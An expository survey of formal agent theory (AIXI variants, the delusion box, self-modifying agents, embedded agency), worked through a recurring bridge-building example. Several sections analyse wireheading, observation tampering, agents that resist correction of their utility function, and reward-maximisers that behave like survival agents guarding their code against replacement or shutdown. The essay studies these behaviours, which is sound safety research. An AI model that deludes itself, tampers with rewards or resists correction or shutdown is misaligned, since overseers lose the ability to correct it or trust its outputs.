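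Other researchers doubt that the driver faces a paradox. *The Absent-Minded Driver* accepts that he has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but finds no inconsistency between the two under careful analysis. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* that they had originally aimed to expose problems in the usual model of decisions with imperfect recall.

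The disagreement has limited bearing on the bridge builder. The driver's problem arises because he reaches two decision points in one journey with the same memory, which Piccione and Rubinstein call absent-mindedness. They prove that a person's best plan remains best while they carry it out if there is no absent-mindedness and a further condition about what the person forgets holds. A state-valuing bridge builder that enters the machine at most once and then decides whether to keep its bridge meets both conditions. It would face the driver's problem if the machine kept returning it to the same memory.

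### When acting at random is better

The driver did better by tossing a coin. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that tossing a coin can help only if the agent is absent-minded. If the same memory never recurs within a single run of events, some plan without coin tosses does at least as well as any plan with them.

Orseau and Ring prove a related result about agents that maximise reward (Theorem 3). They describe an environment in which every deterministic agent does badly forever, while an agent that acts at random does well.

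The environment gives no reward for the first two steps and records the agent's second action. After that, it gives a reward of 1 if the agent's action differs from that second action and 0 if it is the same. The agent's memory contains only the latest observation, which shows whether it has just received a reward.

A deterministic agent always takes the same action when it has the same memory. At step 2 its memory shows a reward of 0, and it takes some action. At step 3 its memory is the same, so it repeats the action and gets a reward of 0 again. This continues forever, and the agent has no record of how long it has lasted.

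An agent that chooses uniformly among its actions gets a reward whenever its second action differs from its first. The paper gives its average reward as $1/|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of available actions. This appears to be a slip, because $1/|A|$ is the probability that the two actions match, so the average should be $1 - 1/|A|$. The two figures are equal when there are two actions, but with ten actions the average is 0.9, not 0.1. The theorem holds either way, because the deterministic agent gets 0.

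The agent doesn't need to act entirely at random. Suppose it can either pull a lever or press a button. After a reward of 0, it pulls the lever 99% of the time and presses the button 1% of the time. After a reward of 1, it always presses the button. It will almost certainly pull the lever as its second action. Eventually it will press the button by chance, get a reward, and keep pressing it forever. Its long-run average reward is above 0.99.

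Randomness helps here only because the agent cannot remember its second action. A deterministic agent with perfect memory could learn the rule and then avoid that action every time. Orseau and Ring suggest that stochastic policies may be necessary in some universes, perhaps including ours. The theorem supports this for agents that may return to the same memory state without knowing it. It gives the bridge builder no reason to choose at random whether to enter the machine, because entering is worse for it under every policy.

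### The regress and a prior over memories

To use its memory as evidence, a modification-aware agent has to know how likely each environment was to produce that memory. Orseau and Ring found that this leads to a regress. To choose an action, the agent must predict what it will do after receiving its next memory. But its future self won't know what came before that memory, so it will have to consider every earlier memory it might have had and what it would have done after each. The agent's predictions about its future therefore depend on how it will reconstruct its past, which in turn depends on how it plans. AIXI doesn't have this problem because it knows its past.

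Their solution is to treat every sequence of past actions as equally likely. The probability of a memory $m$ is then

$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_q w_q \sum_t \frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma}\; f_q(m,t),$$

where $w_q$ is the prior weight of program $q$, and $f_q(m,t)$ is the fraction of all action sequences of length $t$ after which $q$ would return $m$. The agent doesn't know the time, so the formula adds up the possible steps. It gives each the weight $\gamma_t$ that the agent already uses for that step in its planning, divided by the total of those weights, $\Gamma$.

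Orseau and Ring illustrate this with three environments and two actions, 0 and 1. The "copycat" environment returns a list of the agent's actions so far. The "static" environment always returns the same string. The "print ones" environment returns one 1 after the first step, two 1s after the second, and so on. The table shows how much each environment contributes to the probability of two memories of length $L$, leaving out the common factor $1/\Gamma$. $K(L)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the number $L$.

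| Environment | A patternless string | A string of ones |
|---|---|---|
| Copycat | $w_{\text{copy}}\,\gamma_L\,2^{-L}$ | $w_{\text{copy}}\,\gamma_L\,2^{-L}$ |
| Static | About $2^{-L}$ | About $2^{-K(L)}$ |
| Print ones | 0 | $w_{\text{ones}}\,\gamma_L$ |

Suppose the agent finds twenty ones in its memory. In the copycat environment, only one of about a million possible action sequences would have produced them, while "print ones" produces them whatever the agent does. The agent will therefore conclude that the ones are almost certainly not a record of its own actions.

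This conclusion could be badly wrong. If the agent's policy is always to output 1, the copycat environment was certain to produce twenty ones, and the formula underestimates that environment's contribution by a factor of about a million. Treating all past actions as equally likely stops the regress but ignores what the agent knows about itself.

The bridge builder would also make worse decisions because of this. With two possible actions, working and entering, the method assumes that the builder entered with probability 0.5. If the builder found the memory "worked, good", it would be 59% confident in its bridge, even if its policy was never to enter and the right figure was 97%. If the smaller bridge were worth 0.6, the builder would tear down a bridge that was almost certainly sound. The belief-maximising agent would still enter under this assumption, because its later confidence would be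 0.59 if it entered and would average 0.51 if it worked.

A better method would let the agent learn its own habits. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents with a prior over hypotheses that cover both their own behaviour and the environment. Such an agent could in principle estimate how often it enters machines instead of assuming it does so half the time.

### How to count a memory that recurs

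Orseau and Ring's formula gives more weight to an environment that produces the same memory many times. A memory $m$ has probability 1 in an environment that always returns it, but only $\gamma_T/\Gamma$ in one that runs through all possible memories and reaches $m$ once, at step $T$. Orseau and Ring considered counting only the first occurrence of a memory, but were not sure that this would reflect the memory's real probability.

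An example from Piccione and Rubinstein supports counting every occurrence. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a person will face a decision once or twice, and the person can't tell the occasions apart. One rule divides each outcome's probability among its occasions, so the person always thinks there is a 50% chance of being in the one-decision case. On each occasion, somebody offers a bet that pays \$1.10 in that case and loses \$1 in the other. The person accepts every time because each bet seems worth 5 cents. But they lose twice in the two-decision case, so they lose 45 cents on average. If they counted each occasion separately, they would put the chance of the one-decision case at one third and refuse.

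Orseau and Ring's formula gives less weight to later occasions, but this doesn't bring back the problem, because the formula takes its weights from the agent's own planning. Suppose the second occasion counts half as much as the first. The person then puts the chance of the first case at 40% and would accept a bet that paid \$1.60, which loses 20 cents on average. But an agent that plans with these weights also cares half as much about losing the second dollar, so by its own measure the bet gains 5 cents.

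Orseau and Ring leave the question open. They think there may be no perfect way to assign probabilities to memories, and that this might be the deepest lesson of their work.

### What if the memory itself is the goal?

An agent with the right probabilities might still enter the machine, depending on what it values. In the value function above, the utility $u(o)$ depends on the agent's next memory. If the designer sets $u(o)$ to 1 whenever the latest entry is "good", a memory the machine wrote counts as much as one the agent got by working. The agent then compares 1 with 0.74 and enters, even though it knows the new memory will be false.

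Orseau and Ring do not discuss this consequence, but their formula can be changed to avoid it. The formula already includes the environment and the true history, even though the agent's policy can use only its memory. A designer could therefore replace $u(o)$ with a utility $U(\nu, hao)$ that depends on what really happens, much as Mennen's utility depends on a program and the agent's actions. When the agent chose its policy at the start of its life, it would again compare 0.8 with 0.3 and refuse.

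The agent's memory is now part of the world, so $U$ must not depend on what is recorded there, just as it must not depend on what the camera shows. If the designer wants the agent to build the bridge itself, $U$ must depend on the agent's action in the true history, because the record will read "worked" whether or not the agent did the work.

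## What changes when the agent's own code is part of the world it models?

So far, the owner of the deluding machine could change the bridge builder's signals and memory, but not the program that chooses its actions. Suppose he now offers to rewrite that program. He could give the agent a utility function that assigns every outcome the highest score, or change how it draws conclusions from its history.

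After such a rewrite, a different program will make the agent's choices. To decide whether to accept it, the agent has to predict what that program will do and choose whether to judge the results by its current standards or the new program's.

### The simpleton gambit

*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) studies AIXI-like agents that can change their own code. The environment can read the code but cannot write to it, so what happens to an agent may depend on its current code.

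They test their agents with an offer called the simpleton gambit. In the version printed in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2011), edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, a famous scientist whom you trust completely offers you an operation. It will make you happy forever, all-knowing or immortal, whichever you choose, but will also make you "as intelligent as a stone". The operation also has a small chance of going wrong.

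For a reward-maximising agent, being happy forever means receiving a reward of 1 at every step. Suppose it expects 0.6 per step if it declines the operation, and 0 if the operation fails. It should accept if the probability of success is above 0.6, because it doesn't need its intelligence if the rewards will arrive without it. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* reaches the same conclusion for any agent that maximises utility, as long as the prize is real. An agent that is wrong about the prize does very badly, because it can no longer act to recover.

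The state-valuing bridge builder has no interest in the scientist's three prizes. If it became a stone, the probability of a sound bridge would be 0.3, the same as if it entered the deluding machine. If it keeps working, the probability is 0.8, so it declines. But it should accept if the scientist credibly promises to finish the bridge with probability 0.9. It would then give up its intelligence without holding any false belief about what it gets in return.

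### Three ways to judge a rewrite

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) divides each action into two parts. One acts on the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function the agent will use from the next step on. The paper deliberately exaggerates the agent's power by letting it make essentially any modification at any time.

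In their example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. It finds a bug that lets it type a command setting its utility to 1 whatever happens. The command doesn't change the reward signal, so they do not count it as wireheading.

Whether the command looks attractive depends on how the agent computes value. Let $h'$ be the history one step after the agent takes action $a$, and let $\gamma$ be the discount on later steps. The agent now has utility function $u_{\text{now}}$ and policy $\pi$, and the action installs $u_{\text{next}}$ or $\pi_{\text{next}}$. Leaving out some indices, the three candidate value functions are:

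$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}}(ha) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_{\text{next}}(h') + \gamma\, V^{\pi}(h')\big]$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}}(ha) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_{\text{now}}(h') + \gamma\, V^{\pi}(h')\big]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}}(ha) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_{\text{now}}(h') + \gamma\, V^{\pi_{\text{next}}}(h')\big]$$

In each line, $V$ is the value of following the policy shown from $h'$ onward, computed by the same rule. The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant and realistic agents both use their present utility function. The ignorant agent expects to keep its present policy, while the realistic agent predicts its later actions from the policy it is about to install.

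Suppose the bridge takes two days. On the first day the agent works, and at no cost it may also install a utility function that scores every outcome as 1. On the second day it can finish the bridge, which will then be sound with probability 0.8, or idle, which leaves a chance of 0.3. An agent with the new utility function has no reason to finish, so assume that it idles. If only the final result counts, the agents value their options on the first day as follows:

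| Agent | Keeps its utility function | Installs the new one | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 | 1 | Installs |
| Ignorant | 0.8 | 0.8 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.8 | 0.3 | Keeps |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general theorem for each row. Theorem 14 shows that installing the constant utility function at every step is optimal for the hedonistic agent after any history. The agent then scores 1 at every step, whatever it does in the world, for a total of $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, and no policy can score higher. The theorem also holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its later actions, because that agent still judges outcomes by its future self's utility function.

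The ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in one modification (Theorem 15). It can therefore damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and wrecks its own computer.

The realistic agent makes only harmless modifications (Theorem 16). If its first policy, $\pi_1$, is optimal, then every later policy $\pi_t$ that it comes to use satisfies

$$Q_1^{\text{realistic}}(h\,\pi_t(h)) = Q_1^{\text{realistic}}(h\,\pi_1(h)),$$

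where the subscript on $Q$ means that the original utility function does the scoring. The proof goes step by step. Suppose the agent considers installing a policy that would act worse than $\pi_1$ after some observation. Because the agent gives every observation a positive probability, this would lower the expected value, and keeping $\pi_1$ would not. An optimal policy therefore never installs it. The agent may still switch to faster code that behaves the same way, or to a policy with terrible instructions for situations that will never arise.

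Hibbard had already asked whether an agent whose utility function prevents self-delusion might change that function to delude itself. He proved that it would not, but he let his agent modify itself only for a strict gain, since he thought it would otherwise have no reason to make the effort. Everitt and colleagues point out that his statement holds even for ignorant agents, and their own theorem lets the agent break ties in any way.

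### What the theorem covers

The utility functions in this theorem score histories. A state-valuing agent's expected utility, given its history, is also a function of that history, so the result extends to a realistic bridge builder if the rewrite has no direct effect on the bridge. Under that condition, the agent refuses to let the machine's owner lower its standards.

Theorem 16 assumes that what the agent observes does not depend on its modifications. The simpleton gambit breaks this assumption, because the scientist rewards the agent for modifying itself. A realistic agent can therefore accept a good enough gambit without contradicting the theorem.

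The theorem also does not stop the agent from tampering with its observations. Everitt and colleagues say in a footnote that their chess player might still alter the chessboard program so that it sends high rewards. A realistic reward-maximising agent would keep its utility function intact and use the delusion box, because doing so serves its original goal.

An agent that preserves its original utility function will resist attempts to correct any mistake in it. The agent may also rewrite itself to stop exploring if the designer built in more exploration than its expected utility justifies.

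### Rewriting the rule for beliefs

Everitt and colleagues model changes to the agent's policy and utility function but hold its beliefs fixed. A machine that altered how the agent weighs evidence would fall outside their model if its effect on the agent's beliefs mattered in itself. If that effect matters only through the agent's later actions, the agent can treat it as a change of policy, since a policy is any rule that turns histories into actions.

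The bridge builder can replace its bridge after an honest signal, which makes its plan worth 0.85. The owner now offers it a new rule of inference under which it would dismiss every "bad" signal and stay certain that its bridge is sound. If it adopted this rule, it would never replace the bridge, and its plan would be worth 0.8. A realistic, state-valuing agent compares the two plans using its present beliefs and refuses the rule.

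A belief-maximising agent accepts, because the new rule will make it certain. It makes the hedonistic agent's error with beliefs in place of goals. Perfect memory does not protect it, because the agent's later estimates had to average out to its present one only while it kept updating with the same probabilities. With the new rule, it can remember the whole transaction, including why it accepted, and still be sure of the bridge.

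### When a reward-maximising agent behaves like a survivor

Ring and Orseau combine the delusion box with an environment that can write the agent's code as well as read it. At each step the agent sends out a program for the box, an ordinary action and a proposal for its own next code. The environment returns an observation together with the code $c$ that will actually run next. The agent's value function takes this into account:

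$$v_t(h,a) = \sum_{o = \langle o'',\,c\rangle} \rho(o \mid ha)\,\big[w(t,|h'|)\,u(h') + v_t(h', c(h'))\big], \qquad h' = hao$$

Here $o''$ is the ordinary part of the observation, and $c(h')$ is the action that the returned code will choose. This makes the agent realistic in the sense above.

For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. They argue that a fully informed reward-maximising agent is equivalent to it (Statement 6) under two special conditions. The first is that only one program can replace the agent's code, a simpleton that repeats one action forever and sets the box to output 0. The second is that the agent can falsify its reward and still receive true information about the world, including its true reward.

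Under these conditions the original code always sets the reward to 1, and the simpleton always leaves it at 0. The agent therefore gets a reward exactly when its code has survived, which is also when the survival agent gets its utility.

Ring and Orseau believe that the argument applies more generally and that real reward-maximising agents could behave this way under reasonable circumstances. But the argument depends heavily on how the simpleton sets the box. If the simpleton left the reward stuck at 1, the agent would lose nothing by being replaced and would have no reason to resist. This is the simpleton gambit again, which the same agent accepts. It protects its code only as long as its reward depends on that code. Everitt and colleagues likewise suggest that a hedonistic agent that has rewritten its goal might care only about surviving to enjoy its deluded rewards, or might not care whether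 anyone shuts it down.

A survival agent also stops exploring in some environments (Statement 5). Suppose that whenever the agent takes action 0, the environment deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. Once the agent considers this danger likely enough, it never tries action 0 again, so it will not notice if the danger later disappears.

The delusion box puts the prediction-seeking agent in a harder position. It needs its code intact to keep feeding itself predictable observations, but those observations hide any approaching threat. Looking at the world would help it survive but cause prediction errors. A goal-seeking agent has a similar conflict. It might make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box, or it might decide that pursuing the real goal is less dangerous.

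Ring and Orseau argue that the knowledge-seeking agent does not reduce to a survival agent (Statement 7). They do so using a simpler agent that seeks surprises. This agent must be intact to be surprised, but staying intact does not guarantee a surprise, so it also has to look for one.

"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" does not discuss an agent that values the true state of the world, but its formula has clear implications for one whose utility $u$ depends on whether a bridge exists. The delusion box adds nothing to the value of a plan, so the agent has no reason to delude itself. It also has less reason to survive than the surprise-seeking agent, because the bridge can remain standing without it. It should protect its code as long as no one else would do the job better.

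### AIXI's view from outside

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls AIXI a "dualistic" agent, and AIXI's formula cannot represent a change to its own program. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, observe that AIXI assumes its future versions will maximise expected utility. The ignorant agent makes the same assumption, which by itself makes AIXI indifferent to a rewrite of its code that carries no penalty.

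AIXI can still guard against some rewrites of its code by modelling them as a loss of control over the world. Its list includes a program with the rule "once the agent presses this switch, ignore its actions and continue as if it were idling". AIXI interprets this as a world that stops responding to its actions, while it remains outside that world and keeps choosing them. The forecast is still correct if the replacement code is simple enough for a program to simulate. Orseau and Ring maintain that AIXI cannot predict changes to its own code even in principle. Strictly, that remains true, but predicting a loss of control may be enough for a good decision.

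Suppose an agent with AIXI's beliefs cares about the bridge, and it thinks there is a 10% chance that the switch will cut off its control in this way. Otherwise the switch does nothing. Pressing it is worth

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.75,$$

so the agent leaves it alone. But if pressing the switch also unlocked tools that raised its chance of success to 0.86, pressing would be worth about 0.80, slightly more than not pressing, and the agent would take the risk. With a more realistic estimate of the danger it would refuse.

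The agent would struggle to get that estimate from experience, because both hypotheses predict the same observations until it presses the switch, and afterwards it may no longer be there to learn. A trainer could try to warn it with punishments that grow as it gets closer to danger. *The Problem with AIXI* considers this method for an agent near a cliff. The agent would notice the trainer's hands moving towards the punishment button, suspect that there would be no punishment without the hands, and test the idea when it got the chance.

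### Would its actions seem to matter?

Paul Christiano's *AIXI and Existential Despair* raises a more basic problem for an approximation of AIXI that runs on a physical computer. Christiano compares two models of the world that differ on whether the agent controls anything.

In the first model, the agent's output drives the wire that leaves the computer. The second model simulates the computer along with everything else. The simulated computer drives the wire, and the model ignores the agent's output. As long as the computer works as designed, both models predict the same observations. The second model is shorter because it does not have to specify where the agent's output enters the world.

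If the second model is 20 bits shorter, it gets about a million times as much weight. In that model the bridge's chances are the same whatever the agent outputs, so it doesn't affect which plan the agent prefers. The choice depends on the small remaining weight, which the sensible first model shares with all sorts of strange ones. Christiano concludes that the agent would doubt that its decisions had any effect and would behave erratically. It might refuse the deluding machine or enter it, and its concern for the bridge would not determine which.

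The argument does not apply to the ideal AIXI in the same form. No program on AIXI's list contains an exact copy of AIXI, so the second model could predict AIXI's observations indefinitely only if AIXI's behaviour became simple enough to simulate. This gives little protection to an approximation that someone might build, since a program can simulate the approximation.

Another reply is that the agent does not need to recognise the computer as itself. It could learn that its actions take effect through a certain object and look after that object, as a driver looks after a car. This is plausible for a robot's arm, because the agent can lose one arm and learn from the loss, but it is less convincing for the computer that does the learning, because the agent could not learn after losing it.

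### An agent that the world computes

Orseau and Ring's 2012 work on embedded intelligence removes the outside position altogether. They first let the environment return the agent's whole next policy, including its code and memory, while an external device still runs the code. Then they remove the external device too, so that the environment itself computes the agent. If $\pi_t$ is the content of the agent's part of the world at step $t$, its value is

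$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

This formula contains no actions and no step-by-step maximization. The only choice is the initial program, $\pi_1$, whose length the designers limit. After that, the environment's computation determines everything the agent does. Whether the agent would refuse the machine therefore depends on what the best initial program would do.

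Orseau and Ring illustrate the framework with a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, where the agent is one pattern among the cells. The utility function might be 1 as long as a certain part of the agent, its "heart", keeps its pattern. The agent would then have to avoid any moving patterns that could destroy the heart. Or the utility function might count the cells that are on in the whole grid.

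A designer could equally let $u$ depend on the cells that make up a bridge. The best initial program would then refuse any machine that only rearranged the program's cells and kept it from building. If $u$ depended only on the agent's cells, a forged memory of a bridge would count as much as a genuine memory. The earlier distinction between altering the agent's signals, its memory and its code matters much less here, because all three are cells, and the boundary between the agent and its surroundings can blur as soon as they interact.

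The best program with the right utility function would therefore refuse to be deluded, but this result does not show how to find that program. Orseau and Ring note that the program need not contain a representation of the utility function, so a designer could not check its values by reading its code. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the most extreme version of the framework is useful as a theory of intelligence, because it makes so few assumptions.

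In earlier theories, researchers hoped to guarantee that an agent would eventually do as well as every other agent in every environment. No reward-maximising agent can do this if environments can contain its code, because such an environment can give that agent a reward of 0 forever and all others a reward of 1.

### Treating actions as something to predict

Wyeth and Hutter try a smaller change to AIXI. Their agent, joint AIXI, applies the universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and observations, so it has to predict its own actions as well as what the world does.

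Joint AIXI's prior can go wrong even in a very simple environment that returns each action as the next observation. For some sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the correct observations shrinks towards 0 as the sequence grows (Theorem 7). AIXI's usual prior gives this copying environment a fixed share of its weight, so the corresponding probability never falls below that share (Theorem 8). The universal prior's probabilities can add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 at each step is enough for the agent's predictions to become accurate in any deterministic environment that keeps producing observations (Theorem 11).

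A copying environment is much like a delusion box that displays whatever the agent requests. An agent that failed to learn that the environment was copying it would misjudge the box. But the sequences that cause this failure are incomputable, and the proof lets an adversary choose them. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence by its own choices. They prove nothing about delusion, so it is an open question whether this agent would refuse to be deluded, even with a suitable utility function.

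Another feature of joint AIXI bears more directly on refusal. When the agent considers an action, hypotheses that expected the action gain weight. Suppose a bridge builder that reasons this way assigns probability 0.99 to the machine being a mere deluder and 0.01 to it being a genuine machine that always finishes the bridge. It also expects to enter a deluding machine with probability 0.001 and a genuine one with probability 0.9. If it enters, the probability that the machine is genuine becomes

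$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 0.90.$$

Entering then seems to be worth about $0.90 \times 1 + 0.10 \times 0.3 = 0.93$, so the agent gives up its work, which is worth 0.8. It enters because it believes it would enter only genuine machines. An agent that did not treat its own choice as evidence would value entering at about 0.31 and refuse.

This example applies Wyeth and Hutter's weighting rule but is not one of their results. The agent mispredicts its own behavior. Its choice can depend only on its history, which is the same whichever machine it faces, so it should expect to be equally likely to enter either kind. If it did, entering would not be evidence about which kind of machine it faced, and the agent would refuse to enter.

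Wyeth and Hutter also discuss Self-AIXI, a variant that is uncertain about its own policy but avoids the mistake because its prior treats the policy and the environment as independent. They show that its predictions about the environment match AIXI's up to a constant factor. A Self-AIXI that maximised reward would still have AIXI's reason to use the delusion box.

### Agents with a hypothesis about themselves

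*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* drops the assumption that an agent is independent of its environment, because each hypothesis its self-predicting agents consider describes a whole universe, including the agent. An agent's predictions can converge to the truth only if one of its hypotheses describes the universe it inhabits, a condition researchers call a grain of truth.

AIXI's list of hypotheses cannot include a universe that contains AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than anything on the list. The paper avoids this problem with reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. With such an oracle, the agent and its hypotheses can be equally hard to compute, so a hypothesis can include the agent.

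Christiano's second model is less damaging when the agent's own code is part of the world it models. A universe that simulates the agent no longer has to ignore the agent's output, because a model of that universe also predicts the agent's action. The agent compares plans by asking what else would be true in the universes where it takes each action.

The paper identifies this way of choosing with evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news if one learned one had taken it. Causal decision theory instead considers only what an action would cause. The paper proves that, under its simplicity-based prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about the environment, so we cannot just assume that the two theories agree.

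Modelling its own code can make an agent more likely to refuse delusion. Suppose two identical agents are each building a bridge, and each values only its own bridge. If both keep working, each bridge has a 0.8 probability of being sound. The machine's owner offers to raise that probability by 0.1 for any agent that enters, but the other agent then loses the entrant's help, which lowers the probability for the other agent's bridge by 0.3. Entering gains an agent 0.1 whatever the other does, so an agent that reasons causally enters. If both enter, the probability for each bridge falls to 0.6. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice compares 0.8 with 0.6 and refuses.

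The same kind of reasoning led the previous bridge builder into the machine. A grain of truth in the agent's prior does not reliably prevent that error, because convergence applies only to predictions about the history that actually occurs. An agent that has always refused to enter has no experience of entering, so its estimate of what would happen may still come largely from its prior.

The agents in the paper maximise reward, and an accurate model of itself gives such an agent no reason to avoid the delusion box. If a self-predicting agent values the bridge instead, its refusal depends on having correct beliefs about the worlds in which it enters the box, and the paper's general results on prediction do not show that it will have them.

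Such idealised agents are also badly suited to representing rewrites that change how fast an agent thinks. Wyeth and Hutter praise an earlier AIXI variant based on reflective oracles, but they find it unclear how it would treat repeated self-improvement, because the variant assumes unlimited computation. A machine that made the bridge builder think more slowly raises the same difficulty. An agent with unlimited computation cannot be slowed down, so the model does not show how much the builder should give up to avoid that machine.
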